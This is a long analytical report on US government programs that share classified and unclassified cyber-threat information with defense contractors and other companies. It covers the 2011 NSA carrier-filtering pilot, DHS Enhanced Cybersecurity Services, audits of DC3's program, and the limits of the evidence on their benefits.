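In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on U.S. Strategic Command and U.S. Cyber Command* (2012), Senator Carl Levin said the NSA gave its signatures either directly to a contractor, which used them on its own network, or to a carrier such as AT&T or Verizon, which used them to filter the contractor's internet traffic. Contractors paid the carriers for the filtering, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon cyber-threat sharing program lost participants* (2012).

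A carrier can do this because the contractor's internet traffic passes through its equipment. The carrier keeps the signatures on secure systems run by cleared staff, so they never enter the contractor's ordinary network. If an intelligence agency refused to declassify a hacking group's domain name, a carrier could still block the domain for Aldergate Avionics, the hypothetical radar company, without revealing the name to Aldergate's technicians.

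The carriers did the filtering, so the government did not have to look at private traffic. In August 2011, William Lynn, the deputy secretary of defense, said the government was "not monitoring, intercepting, or storing any private sector communications," according to Dark Reading's *DOD Expanding Contractor Cybersecurity Program*. General Keith Alexander, who led both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, told senators that he did not want either organization inside private networks. He thought industry should monitor the networks and tell the government what it saw.

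The legal work took longer than the technical work. In emails from DHS (2011), a Department of Defense privacy official wrote on May 11 that the pilot had started, although the department had not finished its privacy assessment. In December, government lawyers were still drafting questions for contractors about how they monitored their networks and obtained consent. Consent matters because US wiretapping law restricts intercepting messages, and a carrier that filters a company's email scans messages from outsiders as well as employees.

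Sources disagree about when the pilot began. The May 11 email is the best evidence because the official wrote it at the time, but Dark Reading gives June, and Alexander later told Congress August. Lynn said on August 16 that the pilot was about halfway through its 90 days, which implies a start in early July. Some of these dates may refer to particular stages, such as the first use of more sensitive signatures. Whichever date is right, the pilot ran well past 90 days, since the government was still meeting with the contractors about it in December.

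### How the filters work

DHS's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* describes three kinds of filtering that providers offered in the service that grew out of the pilot:

- Domain name sinkholing diverts requests for malicious domains. Before a computer can connect to a website, it asks a directory server for the numerical address that belongs to the site's domain name. The provider runs this server and compares each request with the classified list. If the name is on the list, the server does not give out the real address and can return the address of a harmless machine instead. A spy's program on an infected computer then cannot reach the site that controls it.
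- Email filtering holds back messages that match a signature before they reach the company's staff.
- Netflow analysis uses records of connections, which typically list the addresses involved, the time and the amount of data, but not the content. The provider looks for connections to suspicious addresses and alerts the company. This method detects attacks but does not block them.

All three methods require someone to know about the attack in advance. Attackers can register a new domain in minutes, or alter a malicious file slightly so that it no longer matches the signature. A malicious program can also avoid a sinkhole by connecting directly to an IP address. An old signature is therefore often useless, even if it was highly secret when the NSA wrote it.

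Blocking an attack can also reveal part of a classified signature. If hackers notice that one of their domains has stopped working at several defense contractors but still works elsewhere, they may guess that it is on a blocklist. The NSA therefore has some reason to withhold its most sensitive signatures even from a carrier it trusts completely.

### Lynn's figures and the Carnegie Mellon study

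Lynn gave the first public results on August 16, 2011, at a conference for the department's technology suppliers. He said the pilot had already stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions and had shown "us hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen." If "us" meant the government, officials were learning from the pilot about attacks on contractors, which is useful but different from giving contractors new information. Lynn was hoping to bring in more companies, and Miles does not report how Lynn counted intrusions, so an infected email sent to 200 employees could have counted as one attempt or 200.

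The department also commissioned an independent assessment from Carnegie Mellon University. It gave the study to Congress but did not publish it. The findings are known from Levin's opening statement in March 2012 and from a Washington Post article summarized in the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*.

According to Levin, the researchers concluded that the NSA had provided few signatures the companies did not already know. The companies often detected advanced attackers by methods that did not use signatures and that the NSA probably did not know about. Such methods look for unusual behavior, like an office computer sending out large files at night. Levin did not say how many detections came from new NSA data.

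The Benton Institute's summary adds that the signatures were "stale when deployed" in the early stages. In many cases they stopped only attacks that the companies could have blocked themselves. The researchers were more positive about the delivery method, finding that the carriers could be trusted with NSA data and that the government could avoid monitoring private networks directly. They also thought the measures could particularly help companies with less mature defenses.

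Alexander mostly accepted the criticism of the early signatures. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Budget Request for Information Technology and Cyber Operations Programs* (2012), he explained that when the pilot began, the government had not yet worked out how to share all of its sensitive signatures with industry in classified form, so the early results were not much different from what companies already got on their own. "That was our fault," he said. His admission is strong evidence because his own agency supplied the signatures and he had reason to defend them.

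His claim that the signatures then improved is harder to check. He said companies saw their value "in specific cases" but described none of the cases, which may have been classified. He also told senators that the Carnegie Mellon assessment came early in the pilot. But the emails from DHS show that a Carnegie Mellon professor was still arranging to talk to officials in November 2011, about six months after the pilot started. The researchers may have used signature data from the first few weeks and done the interviews later. If not, the early problems lasted for much of the year.

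### How both accounts can be true

Lynn counted blocked attempts, some of which might have failed anyway. The Carnegie Mellon researchers instead asked what the NSA's data added to the companies' own defenses.

Suppose that the filters block 300 attempts. The companies already have signatures for 270 of them, so their own tools would have stopped those attempts anyway. Of the remaining 30, another 25 would have failed because the employee ignored the email or because a different tool noticed the attack. The classified data has then prevented 300 − 270 − 25 = 5 intrusions. An official could truthfully report that the pilot had stopped hundreds of attempts, and a researcher could truthfully report that it had added little. (These numbers are invented, because neither Lynn nor Levin gave the real ones.)

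Preventing five intrusions might still be worth a great deal. Most attempted intrusions achieve little, but one successful theft of a fighter aircraft's design could cost more than the entire pilot program. Counting new signatures gives the same weight to a rare attack by a foreign intelligence service as to a common criminal one. The NSA is more likely to have unique information about foreign intelligence services than about criminals, so a few detections could account for most of the benefit.

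Classified information can also help in ways that don't involve signatures. Alexander told the senators that the NSA, watching networks abroad, had once seen an adversary trying to take about three gigabytes of data from a defense contractor. The agency had to contact the contractor to warn it, which Alexander compared to sending a letter by regular mail to a company under attack. He did not say whether the warning arrived in time. The NSA's advantage was that it could see a theft the victim may not have noticed, and loading more signatures into a filter would not necessarily have helped.

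The finding about companies with less mature defenses is plausible, but it gives limited support for using classified data, because a company with poor security benefits from almost any good filter, including one that uses only unclassified signatures. Basic maintenance would help it even more. A former head of the NSA's defensive branch told Alexander that "hygiene," which includes configuring systems properly, could stop 80% of attacks. The researchers would have had to compare the NSA's filter with an ordinary commercial one to show that companies with poor security need classified signatures.

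### What the pilot could not measure

The department had no control group of similar companies without the NSA's signatures, so nobody can tell from the pilot how many intrusions the protected companies would otherwise have suffered. The department could have given the signatures to a randomly chosen half of the companies first and to the rest a few months later, then searched all the companies' traffic records for successful connections to the malicious domains. This would have let it estimate the benefit, but it would have had to leave some contractors exposed to attacks that officials knew about.

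A simpler check is whether a company's own tools already had each signature. Alexander told the House committee that the government knew from a company's defenses whether it had a particular signature. He said the government could also see afterwards which companies had lacked one, because attackers had got in. If the NSA recorded this throughout the pilot, its records could show how many of its signatures were new to each company, but the government does not appear to have published them.

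The companies were also unusual in that they volunteered, handled sensitive defense work, and in some cases could detect advanced attackers without signatures. Companies with good security gain less from outside data, so the pilot may understate the benefit to a small supplier such as Pinecrest Castings, the hypothetical forty-employee foundry. But foreign intelligence services are more interested in large defense contractors than in most companies, and a business they aren't attacking would gain little from the NSA's signatures, even if its own security was poor.

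The pilot was also short for this kind of question. Serious attacks by intelligence services are rare at any one company, so a filter might run for months before the attack it is most needed for occurs. If Alexander is right that the better signatures arrived later, an average over the whole period would combine results from two quite different services.

### Price and withdrawals

Some companies decided that the service was not worth the money or effort. A Department of Defense spokesman confirmed in October 2012 that five of the first 17 companies had withdrawn during operational testing to put their resources into "other corporate priorities," Nextgov reported. One of the carriers withdrew at the end of the pilot.

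In March, Alexander had told the House committee that the companies that were initially less favorable had changed their minds and reentered the pilot. But in October, four of the five companies that had left were only considering a return, and to a modified version in which the government would send them signatures directly, without a carrier. Alexander may have meant other companies. The four companies' interest in a direct version suggests that they still saw some value in the signatures and objected partly to the carriers' role or price.

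The price was falling. Alexander informally estimated it at 30 cents to $2 per seat per month, where a seat is roughly one user. A company with 6,000 seats would therefore pay $1,800 to $12,000 a month. Alexander put the upper figure at $6,000, which matches a price of $1 per seat. Pinecrest would pay at most $80 a month for its forty employees, although a carrier might well set a minimum charge for such a small customer.

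Despite the withdrawals, the pilot grew. In March 2012 the department's chief information officer, Teresa Takai, said that about 200 companies took part in its information sharing, 37 of them in the pilot. She thought staffing would limit how many companies could join the wider sharing effort, because the department had to approach each one and work through an agreement with it. Alexander argued that the carriers would solve this, because a carrier that has the signatures can protect one customer or a thousand with the same equipment.

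### Expansion to other industries

The government adopted the carrier method while many of these questions were still open. In May 2012, the Department of Defense and DHS set up a joint version for defense contractors. In February 2013, President Obama ordered DHS to extend it to all 16 sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure, such as energy, banking and water. DHS took over the program from the Department of Defense that month, and it became Enhanced Cybersecurity Services.

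The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) explains how the data traveled:

1. A government agency that collected threat information sent indicators to DHS. Some were as highly classified as Top Secret with additional access controls.
2. Analysts at DHS's computer emergency team checked that each indicator was relevant and looked for personal data that they should not pass on.
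3. DHS sent the approved indicators to an accredited provider over a classified connection.
4. The provider used them to filter its customers' traffic.

A large company could also become an "operational implementer" that received the indicators itself and used them to protect only its own network. It had to meet the same security requirements as a carrier. This was similar to the direct version that some of the pilot's former members wanted, but few companies could easily build the necessary classified facility.

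The expansion let companies without clearances or secure equipment benefit from classified information, because Enhanced Cybersecurity Services required these only of the provider. Pinecrest could have had a carrier block a Top Secret domain name that even Aldergate was not cleared to read.

### What the 2014 audit found

The inspector general's auditors examined the service between November 2013 and March 2014. They interviewed officials and providers and reviewed documents, but did not test whether the service stopped attacks. Their evidence is mainly about enrollment and data quality.

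Enrollment was low, with 40 organizations protected as of May 2014. Takai had counted 37 companies in the pilot two years earlier, so enrollment had barely grown, although the two figures may not count participants in the same way. In March 2014, only three of the 16 sectors (defense, energy and communications) were receiving the service. Two providers were operating, and DHS had not added another since it took over in February 2013.

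Alexander had been right that a carrier could add customers easily, but adding carriers was slow. Twenty-two companies had signed agreements to become providers or to protect their own networks, and 60 organizations had expressed interest, so lack of interest does not seem to have been the main problem. Most of the candidates lacked the security capabilities that the service required. DHS also had to vet their staff and buildings and assess the design of their systems, which could take eight months, and it had too few experts to assess many candidates at once. It had completed the whole process for only one provider.

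Providers also had difficulty finding customers. DHS dealt with the providers and left most of the selling to them, so many infrastructure companies may not have known about the service. Both operating providers told the auditors that DHS could do more to promote it. The auditors worried that the limited promotion would also discourage new providers, since a company that expects few customers has little reason to pay for a classified facility.

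The auditors' findings about the indicators are the most relevant to the value of classified data. DHS sent out 50 to 60 indicators at a time, three times a week. One provider complained that some were redundant, that the format varied, and that most of the information was unclassified and available elsewhere. This was only one company's opinion, but only two providers were operating, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers had found much the same in the pilot.

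DHS could not easily have disproved the complaint, because in 2014 its analysts still reviewed the indicators by hand and had no means of checking whether an indicator was accurate or unique to the service. Members of Congress had raised this problem in 2012, when they asked Alexander how the government would know that a classified signature was not already common knowledge. He answered that it should declassify anything widely known and protect the rest, as the Allies protected their ability to read Germany's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. He expected that telling the two apart quickly enough would be the hard part.

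The auditors made three recommendations, and DHS agreed with all of them:

- Provide enough resources to accredit new providers on time. DHS brought in more security experts and planned to hire a contractor by December 2014.
- Improve outreach in all 16 sectors. DHS said it had already given more than 100 briefings and eight webinars that mentioned the service, and it promised a dedicated outreach strategy by October 2014.
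- Develop a system to manage and analyze sensitive and classified indicators. DHS had finished installing one on a Top Secret network on May 16, 2014, so the auditors closed this recommendation at once.

The new system let analysts search for indicators and record links between them. The auditors accepted documents showing that DHS had approved the system for use, and did not check whether the indicators had become more useful. DHS also kept some manual review so that people could check that the filters would not interfere with lawful communications. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it takes time, and hackers may abandon a domain within days.

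### What became of the service

After the audit, DHS accredited more providers and opened the service to more customers. By November 2016, any organization based in the United States could buy it, so an AI developer without a defense contract would have been eligible. The list of providers later shrank.

| Date | Providers | Organizations protected | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | Several carriers | About 20 | Defense contractors in the pilot |
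| March 2012 | Several carriers | 37 | Defense contractors in the pilot |
| Spring 2014 | 2 | 40 | All 16 critical infrastructure sectors |
| November 2016 | 4 | Not stated | Any US-based organization |
| May 2021 | 3 | Not stated | Any US-based organization |

The four providers in 2016 were AT&T, CenturyLink, Verizon and Lockheed Martin, the only one that was not a telecommunications carrier. A fact sheet from CISA (2021), the DHS agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, listed AT&T, Lumen (formerly CenturyLink) and the satellite company Viasat. It described the service as the only commercially available one that used sensitive and classified threat information to protect networks. That may have been true, but this describes the source of the data, not how many additional attacks the service stopped.

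Earlier that year, CISA's *Detection and Prevention* had stressed that the service worked in "near real-time" and was "not a threat feed," meaning customers got the blocking without seeing the indicators. "Near real-time" presumably refers to how quickly a provider acted on a match. A filter can block a connection instantly even if its list of indicators is several days old.

The service has probably closed or become inactive. The latest good evidence that it was operating is the fact sheet from May 2021. CISA has since labeled its *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* as archived content that may not reflect current programs, but it does not appear to have announced a closure or given a reason. The Department of Defense still allowed members of its own program to use the service under the 2024 rule, although the department may have kept that wording from an earlier version. Low demand,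 poor indicators or the cost of classified facilities could each explain a closure or inactivity.

The NSA has continued to use the same basic method for defense contractors. MeriTalk's *NSA Pilot Providing Secure DNS Services to DIB* describes a later NSA pilot in which a commercial company filtered domain requests for a group of contractors. The agency now offers contractors a free filter that combines commercial threat data with its own information, according to DC3 (2024). This avoids one weakness of the 2011 pilot, because the commercial data gives contractors useful protection even when the NSA has nothing new to add. But combining the sources makes the NSA's contribution harder to measure, unless the agency records which blocked domains were missing from the commercial lists.

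## What government auditors found

Auditors found that DC3 generally handled threat information well once it had it. But DC3 had lost track of who was allowed to use its unclassified portal, and contractors often sent it incident reports late and left out important details. The audits also include a rare figure on classified sharing. DC3 reported only five classified threat products for the program's members in 2021 and 2022.

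### Accounts without a clearance

The 2015 Sharing Act requires the inspectors general of seven federal agencies to report to Congress every two years on how their agencies share threat information. An inspector general works inside an agency but does not answer to the managers being audited. After the first round of reports, the DoD Inspector General published a fuller audit in November 2018. It covered DC3, the NSA, Cyber Command and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which helps run the department's networks. Of the four, only DC3 shared threat indicators directly with companies, so only DC3 had to check the clearances of company staff.

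At the time, everyone who used the unclassified portal needed an active clearance of at least Secret. The auditors tested this in four steps:

1. They obtained DC3's list of 881 active users as of April 19, 2017.
2. They picked out the 290 users whose records had an obvious fault, such as an expired request to visit DC3 or no clearance level.
3. They selected 32 of the 290 and looked them up in the department's central clearance database.
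4. They found that 5 of the 32 had no active clearance.

DC3's records listed two of the five as cleared to Top Secret, with expiration dates that had passed about two years earlier. A third did not appear in the central database.

Five out of 32 is 16%, but this rate does not apply to all 881 users, because the auditors looked only at people with faulty records, who were more likely to have a problem. It is not a reliable rate for the 290 either, because the auditors did not choose the 32 at random.

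DC3 then reviewed all 881 accounts and deactivated 429 of them, or 49%, because the users had no active clearance. The problem therefore went well beyond the 290 users with faulty records. Even if DC3 deactivated all 290, it must also have deactivated at least 139 users whose records had looked fine.

The two results are hard to reconcile, though. Most of the people the auditors checked had clearances despite their faulty records, yet about half of all users apparently did not. The auditors got the figure of 429 from DC3 officials and do not describe checking it. DC3 may have used a stricter test and removed people whose paperwork was merely out of date, so the true number of uncleared users may have been lower.

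DC3 used a separate Secret-level portal for classified material, and the auditors reported no uncleared users there, so the finding is not evidence that DC3 gave classified information to uncleared people. But the unclassified portal contained threat information, document libraries, a discussion forum and a chat function. Someone who had left a defense contractor could have kept reading the threat information the government shared with companies.

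Some of the 429 could qualify for access today, because the 2024 rule dropped the clearance requirement. But closing the accounts of people who change jobs is just as important in a program without clearances, and DC3 had not been doing it reliably. During the audit, DC3 built a new user database and told its support staff to search it daily for expired clearances.

### How DC3 handled the information

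The DoD Inspector General was more positive about what DC3 did with the information. DC3 had adequate written procedures for sharing it promptly, removing irrelevant personal data and keeping track of clearances. Cyber Command and the Defense Information Systems Agency lacked adequate procedures for prompt sharing and for removing irrelevant personal data, and clearance tracking did not apply to them.

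The auditors checked all of DC3's 90 incident reports and 38 summaries from 2016 and found no personal data unrelated to a threat. The complete check makes this fairly strong evidence. At the NSA, they selected only 12 items from 135 reports.

The auditors' finding that DC3 shared information on time is weaker. The 2015 Sharing Act does not define "timely," and federal guidance calls only for agencies to share as quickly as operationally practicable. An agency that needs three weeks to approve the release of a domain name could arguably meet that standard. The department also removed the details of this test from the published audit. The auditors tested only unclassified indicators, so they did not measure how long intelligence took to become unclassified.

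All four organizations named obstacles to sharing when the auditors asked. For example, DC3 could not ensure that companies reported every incident, and the NSA could not take in indicators from Homeland Security's automated exchange because of its own storage procedures. None of the four had written the obstacles down or made a plan to deal with them.

The auditors recommended that the department's chief information officer issue a single policy for carrying out the Act, with a requirement to document such obstacles. The officer's deputy agreed in 2018. The inspector general's office, also called the Department of War OIG, still listed the recommendation as open in April 2026.

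A delay of more than seven years looks bad, but the department has a large backlog, with 478 open cybersecurity recommendations in mid-2022, according to DoD OIG's *Summary of Reports and Testimonies Regarding DoD Cybersecurity*. The missing policy probably makes little difference to how DC3 deals with companies, because DC3 has its own procedures. It could matter more at the agencies that supply DC3 with information.

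The directors of DC3 and the NSA did not respond to the draft of the 2018 audit, which contained separate recommendations for each of them. Those recommendations are no longer listed as open, so the auditors were presumably satisfied later.

### Five classified products in two years

Later reviews covered more of the department but went into less detail about DC3. The Intelligence Community OIG's *Unclassified Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2021) assessed eight parts of the department for 2019 and 2020. The auditors judged the policies of DC3 and three other parts sufficient. The other four had no procedure for telling agencies that an indicator they had received was wrong. A wrong indicator can lead a company to block a harmless website. The auditors also checked samples from DC3 and found that it sent and received information on time.

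The joint report contained no recommendations, so the DoD's inspector general issued some separately in May 2022, in *The DoD's Compliance With the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*.

The findings on classified information are the most useful for judging the program as a model. The 2021 joint report states that the department shared no classified indicators or defensive measures with the private sector in 2019 or 2020. The Intelligence Community OIG's *Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2023) states that DC3 produced five classified threat products in 2021 and 2022 and shared them with program members.

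A count of zero is surprising for a program that had a Secret-level portal, but definitions may explain it. A Secret report on how a hacking group operates might count as context rather than as an indicator. DC3 may also have given classified briefings that nobody counted as products.

Five classified reports is still very few compared with the 1,260 threat products of fiscal 2025. Unless classified sharing has grown a great deal, members receive nearly everything in unclassified form. One classified report could be more useful than a hundred routine ones, but the auditors did not describe the five or say how many companies received them.

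Defense officials gave the auditors some likely reasons for the low number. They said that agencies classified too much and that there was no way to move indicators from classified systems to unclassified ones, where companies could use them. They also complained that the department still lacked the overall guidance on sharing that the inspector general had recommended in 2018.

The Defense Department also granted no clearances specifically for sharing threat information in 2021 and 2022. Contractors that hold clearances normally have them because of their defense work. A company without defense work would have to go to another agency for clearances. Homeland Security authorized 742 clearances for private-sector partners in those two years, and the FBI authorized 70. In some cases, the FBI can give company staff short-term access to classified information after a shortened background check.

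The auditors could not tell whether the department received information from other agencies on time in 2021 and 2022. Officials said they received too much of it to keep track. This gap is significant because DC3 cannot promptly warn companies about an attack if another agency takes weeks to report it to the department.

Senior prosecutors told the auditors that they could not remember a case in which information shared under the Act had served as evidence, which may reassure companies that worry about legal trouble. However, the Justice Department does not keep a count of such cases.

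The latest joint report, the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), covers 2023 and 2024. The inspectors general again found that policies were sufficient and sharing was timely, and made no recommendations. DC3 was one of eight defense organizations reviewed, so the report is not an audit of the program itself.

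### Late and incomplete incident reports

The best evidence on what DC3 receives from companies is in *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO examined the incident reports that contractors must file within 72 hours.

DC3 received 1,575 of these reports from 2015 through 2021. GAO grouped reports about the same incident, which left 1,443 incidents, and drew a random sample of 168, spread proportionally across the seven years. Unlike the sample of portal users, this one can be used to make estimates about all 1,443 incidents, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points or less.

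GAO estimated that companies reported 51% of incidents more than four days after discovering them, and 20% of incidents more than 20 days after. It used four days as the cutoff because the records gave dates but not hours, so a report filed within the 72-hour deadline could appear to be a day late. Given the margin of error, the share of late reports was between 43% and 59%.

The auditors also asked DC3 which details mattered most to its work and checked for those:

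| Required detail | What companies reported |
|---|---|
| Outcome of the attack | Successful 36%, failed 9%, unknown 55% |
| Effect on covered defense information | Yes 57%, no 22%, unknown 21% |
| Defense programs or systems involved | Named 60%, none affected 20%, missing or unclear 20% |
| Contract or government contact | Given 87%, missing 13% |

Early reporting only partly explains the unknown outcomes. If a company had filed several reports on an incident, GAO used the latest one to judge completeness. But only about 11% of reports had a follow-up, so most incidents had only one report.

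Companies may also have understood the questions differently. They reported an effect on defense information in 57% of incidents but a successful attack in only 36%. So in at least a fifth of incidents, a company reported an effect on the data without reporting a successful attack.

DC3 officials thought it was unrealistic to expect full details within three days. GAO also spoke to seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin and some much smaller companies. Participants said three days was reasonable for a first report with limited information. DC3 had recruited these companies from the program's members, so they were probably more cooperative than the average contractor.

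The officials gave several other reasons for the problems:

- DC3 cannot enforce the deadline. That is the job of the contracting officer, the government official who manages a company's contract.
- Some companies count an incident as discovered only after an internal review has confirmed it, which can delay a report by several weeks.
- Analysts ask companies for missing details, but this takes a lot of work and companies do not always answer. DCISE lists these inquiries among its analysts' routine tasks.

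The second reason means GAO may have underestimated the delays. If a company gave the date of its internal review as the date of discovery, a report that was weeks late would have appeared to be on time.

GAO could sample only the incidents that companies noticed and reported. After five federal investigations, the Defense Department's inspector general reported common security weaknesses among contractors, according to Mondaq's *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance*. Contractors under investigation are not typical, but a company that neglects security is also less likely to notice an intruder.

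The sample did not include the 4,371 voluntary reports that companies sent over the same seven years, about 620 a year. Those reports could be better, because a company that volunteers one has some interest in the result, or worse, because nobody requires particular details.

The government's own records were also incomplete. Among reports of attacks on the department's networks, 91% lacked the date of discovery and 68% did not show how the attackers got in.

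### What late reports do to other companies

Suppose Pinecrest Castings, the hypothetical foundry, discovers on March 1 that one of its computers has been contacting a hacking group's domain. If Pinecrest reports this by March 4, DCISE can warn Aldergate Avionics and the other members while the hackers are still using the domain. If Pinecrest waits until March 22, the hackers have another 18 days to use it against other companies. The hackers may also have abandoned the domain by the time the warning arrives, so blocking it would achieve nothing. Aldergate can still search its old traffic records for the domain, but it may only learn that its designs have already been stolen.

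Missing details can also weaken DCISE's response. If Pinecrest does not know whether the attack succeeded, DCISE has less reason to treat it as urgent. If Pinecrest does not name the radar program it supplies, analysts may not notice that the same hackers are attacking that program's suppliers one after another, and would then fail to warn the suppliers not yet attacked.

Something similar happened after Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in 2020 in updates to widely used network management software from SolarWinds, a Texas company. DC3 officials told GAO that multiple defense contractors found the code on their systems but did not report it, because they had not seen it run or seen any data leave. Each company may have thought the problem was minor, but their combined reports could have shown that the attackers were using a common supplier.

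DC3 officials generally prefer a complete report to a fast one, except when an attack threatens a company's ability to support the military. A complete report suits analysts who are trying to understand an attack, but a company that wants to block the attack mostly needs the domain name quickly. A short first report followed by a fuller one would serve both purposes, but few companies filed a second report.

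The department itself also caused gaps. Its teams that monitor contractors' connections to its network recorded attacks in a separate system without telling DC3. DC3 officials did not know that those records included attacks on contractors.

### What the department has done since

The department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations. By March 2026, GAO had closed four as implemented, including the one on late and incomplete reports, according to the status page for GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022). The two that remained open concern incident reporting on the department's own networks.

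The case for closing the recommendation on late reports is weak. Since May 2023, the department has briefed contractors on why reporting matters. It also offers them free security services, on the theory that companies with fewer incidents have fewer reports to file. Even if that is true, it does not make the remaining reports faster or more complete. GAO cites no new figures on timeliness or completeness, so nobody outside the department can tell whether half of the reports are still late.

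GAO also closed the recommendation on the separate records of attacks on contractors. A DC3 representative now presents contractors' incident reports twice a week at a meeting that includes Cyber Command and the NSA. Since July 2024, Cyber Command's duty officers have also received advance notice of serious cases. Both changes are useful, but they help DC3 inform others, whereas GAO's original concern was that information was not reaching DC3.

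### Why the audits cannot show whether sharing prevents theft

The auditors checked whether officials had written procedures, closed old accounts, removed personal data and received reports by a deadline. None of them tested whether receiving threat information reduced the amount of data a company lost, and neither did the 2014 audit of Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. In 2018 the DoD Inspector General wrote that organizations can use shared information to improve their security, but gave this as a reason for the audit, and the auditors had not measured it. In July 2025 GAO concluded that the 2015 Sharing Act had made a positive contribution to the amount of sharing.

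DC3's incident reports are too incomplete to show whether the program reduced theft. Companies reported that 36% of attacks had succeeded and that the outcome of another 55% was unknown. The true success rate could therefore have been anywhere from 36% to 91%, even before allowing for sampling error, so a cut from 60% to 50%, for example, would have been undetectable.

Auditors could learn more from the warnings themselves. DC3 knows when it sent each indicator, and members' traffic records show when their computers tried to reach the flagged domain. An auditor could take a sample of warnings and count how many arrived before the first attempt, how many companies had already blocked the domain, and how many blocked it only because of the warning. These counts would show how often a warning arrived in time to be useful, though not the value of the stolen designs.

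## Reported benefits and outside analysis

The program's managers say that 95% of their threat data is not available commercially, but they do not appear to have published how they measured this. Some of the free security services that the government has added have better numbers. In one pilot, for example, outside researchers filed about 400 useful reports of security flaws at 41 small and medium-sized contractors. But no public study appears to compare break-ins at members with break-ins at similar companies that never joined.

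### The 95 percent claim

Kalka, DCISE's director, claimed in his 2026 slides that "95% of our threat data is not commercially available." Host, who interviewed him that May, gave the figure once as 95% and once as "up to 95 percent." The second version is weaker because it could describe only DCISE's best month or its best type of data.

Neither source explains the method. To check the figure, an outsider would need to know at least three things:

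- Which commercial sources did DCISE compare? Security firms sell lists of malicious addresses by subscription, and an address missing from one list may be on another.
- What did it count? A written report about a hacking group is nearly always unique, even if every domain name in it is well known.
- When did it compare them? An indicator that no commercial list has on Monday may be on several by Friday.

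"Not commercially available" could also include free information. DCISE does some of its research in public sources, so an indicator on a public website might count toward the 95%.

A high figure is still plausible, because DCISE draws on contractors' reports and downgraded classified information. But mistakes can also raise the figure, since a harmless address that an analyst lists by accident is unlikely to appear on any commercial list. The Carnegie Mellon researchers who studied the 2011 pilot used a more useful test by checking whether the contractors already knew the signatures.

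The number of usable indicators DC3 reported rose from 64,399 for 2024 to 170,503 for 2025, although the number of threat reports fell from 1,549 to 1,296. Many of the indicators may be repeats, because the all-time total seems to have grown by much less. Kalka's *Enabling Cyber Action* gave a total of 746,000 through 2024, and his 2026 slides put it at 820, which presumably means 820,000. That increase of 74,000 is less than half of DC3's count for 2025.

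Kalka also told Host that members sometimes get information before the public does. DC3 gives an example from January 19, 2024, when DCISE sent out indicators for Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, one day before the wider publication of the software flaws involved. A day's warning can be enough to block an attack, but January 19 was a Friday, so a small company with no weekend security staff may not have read the alert until Monday.

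### From 1,000 indicators to about 20

Suppose DCISE sends 1,000 indicators to Pinecrest Castings, the hypothetical forty-employee foundry. An indicator can block an attack only if it is new to Pinecrest, is linked to hackers who attack similar companies, arrives before the hackers use it, and is in a form Pinecrest's tools can act on.

The table follows the 1,000 indicators through these steps and compares them with a second set that has a smaller share of unique indicators but arrives faster. Every percentage except the 95% is invented for illustration, and even the 95% is generous because Pinecrest may know about some indicators that no commercial firm sells.

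| Step | Unique but slow | Less unique but fast |
|---|---|---|
| New to the company | 95% of 1,000 = 950 | 40% of 1,000 = 400 |
| Relevant to its attackers | 10% of 950 = 95 | 10% of 400 = 40 |
| Arrives before use | 40% of 95 = 38 | 80% of 40 = 32 |
| Its tools can act on it | 50% of 38 = 19 | 75% of 32 = 24 |

Pinecrest gets more usable indicators from the second set, even though the share of new indicators in it is less than half that of the first. If every indicator in the first set were new, Pinecrest would get only one more usable indicator (20 instead of 19). If all the relevant ones arrived in time, it would get about 47.

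Nineteen usable indicators would not prevent 19 break-ins, because some of the attacks would never come or would fail anyway. But the 57 relevant indicators in the first set that arrive too late to stop an attack could still help Pinecrest find an already infected computer.

The last step is a problem for small companies. In 2025 DCISE sent an average of 467 indicators a day, far too many for a technician to load by hand. Members can have their security equipment load indicators automatically, according to DC3's *DCISE Brochure*, but somebody still has to set this up and deal with the alerts.

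### Services that use the intelligence for the company

The government also offers services that do much of this work for the company. DC3's *DoD Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Services* describes them as free and open to the whole defense industrial base, although some of DC3's own services are meant for program members. The main ones work as follows:

- DCISE Cubed monitors traffic. The company shares its firewall's records of connections, and software from a firm called Celerium scores each connection against public, commercial and government threat information. The company can choose to block high-scoring connections automatically. It does not need new hardware.
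- ENSITE, which DC3 launched in 2024, uses a sensor on the company's own network. It looks for unusual patterns in the flow of encrypted data, so it may catch an attack that is not on any list.
- In the vulnerability disclosure program, a company names the websites and other systems that it has on the public internet. Outside researchers look for flaws in them. DC3 confirms that each flaw is real, tells the company, and checks the repair before closing the case.
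- In an adversary emulation test, DC3's testers attack a member's network using methods that DCISE has seen real hackers use. The test may include fake phishing emails.
- The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center offers protective domain-name filtering. The filter stops lookups of malicious domains, much like the sinkholing in Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, but it also draws on commercial data.
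- The same center scans a company's internet-facing systems for flaws. It ranks them by how serious they are and whether hackers are already exploiting them.
- The center's automated penetration testing uses AI to look for ways through a company's internal network. The company gets a picture of the weaknesses and advice on fixing them, and the service can check whether the repairs worked.

The NSA's filter lets an uncleared company benefit from secret information. A technician at Pinecrest would see only that a lookup had failed, not how the NSA knew about the domain.

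Some of these services do not depend on intelligence, though. Outside researchers can find a flaw in a website without knowing anything about the hackers who might exploit it, and DC3 does not require companies to join the program for this service. The results of this service therefore support free security testing but are little evidence of the value of sharing classified information.

### Results and claimed savings

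DCISE Cubed blocks 46,000 threats a month across 350 firewalls, according to Kalka. That is about four a day for each firewall. He gave the same figures in 2025, so they may be out of date. They also don't show how many of the blocked connections were dangerous. Any firewall on the internet constantly receives automated probes, most of which would fail anyway.

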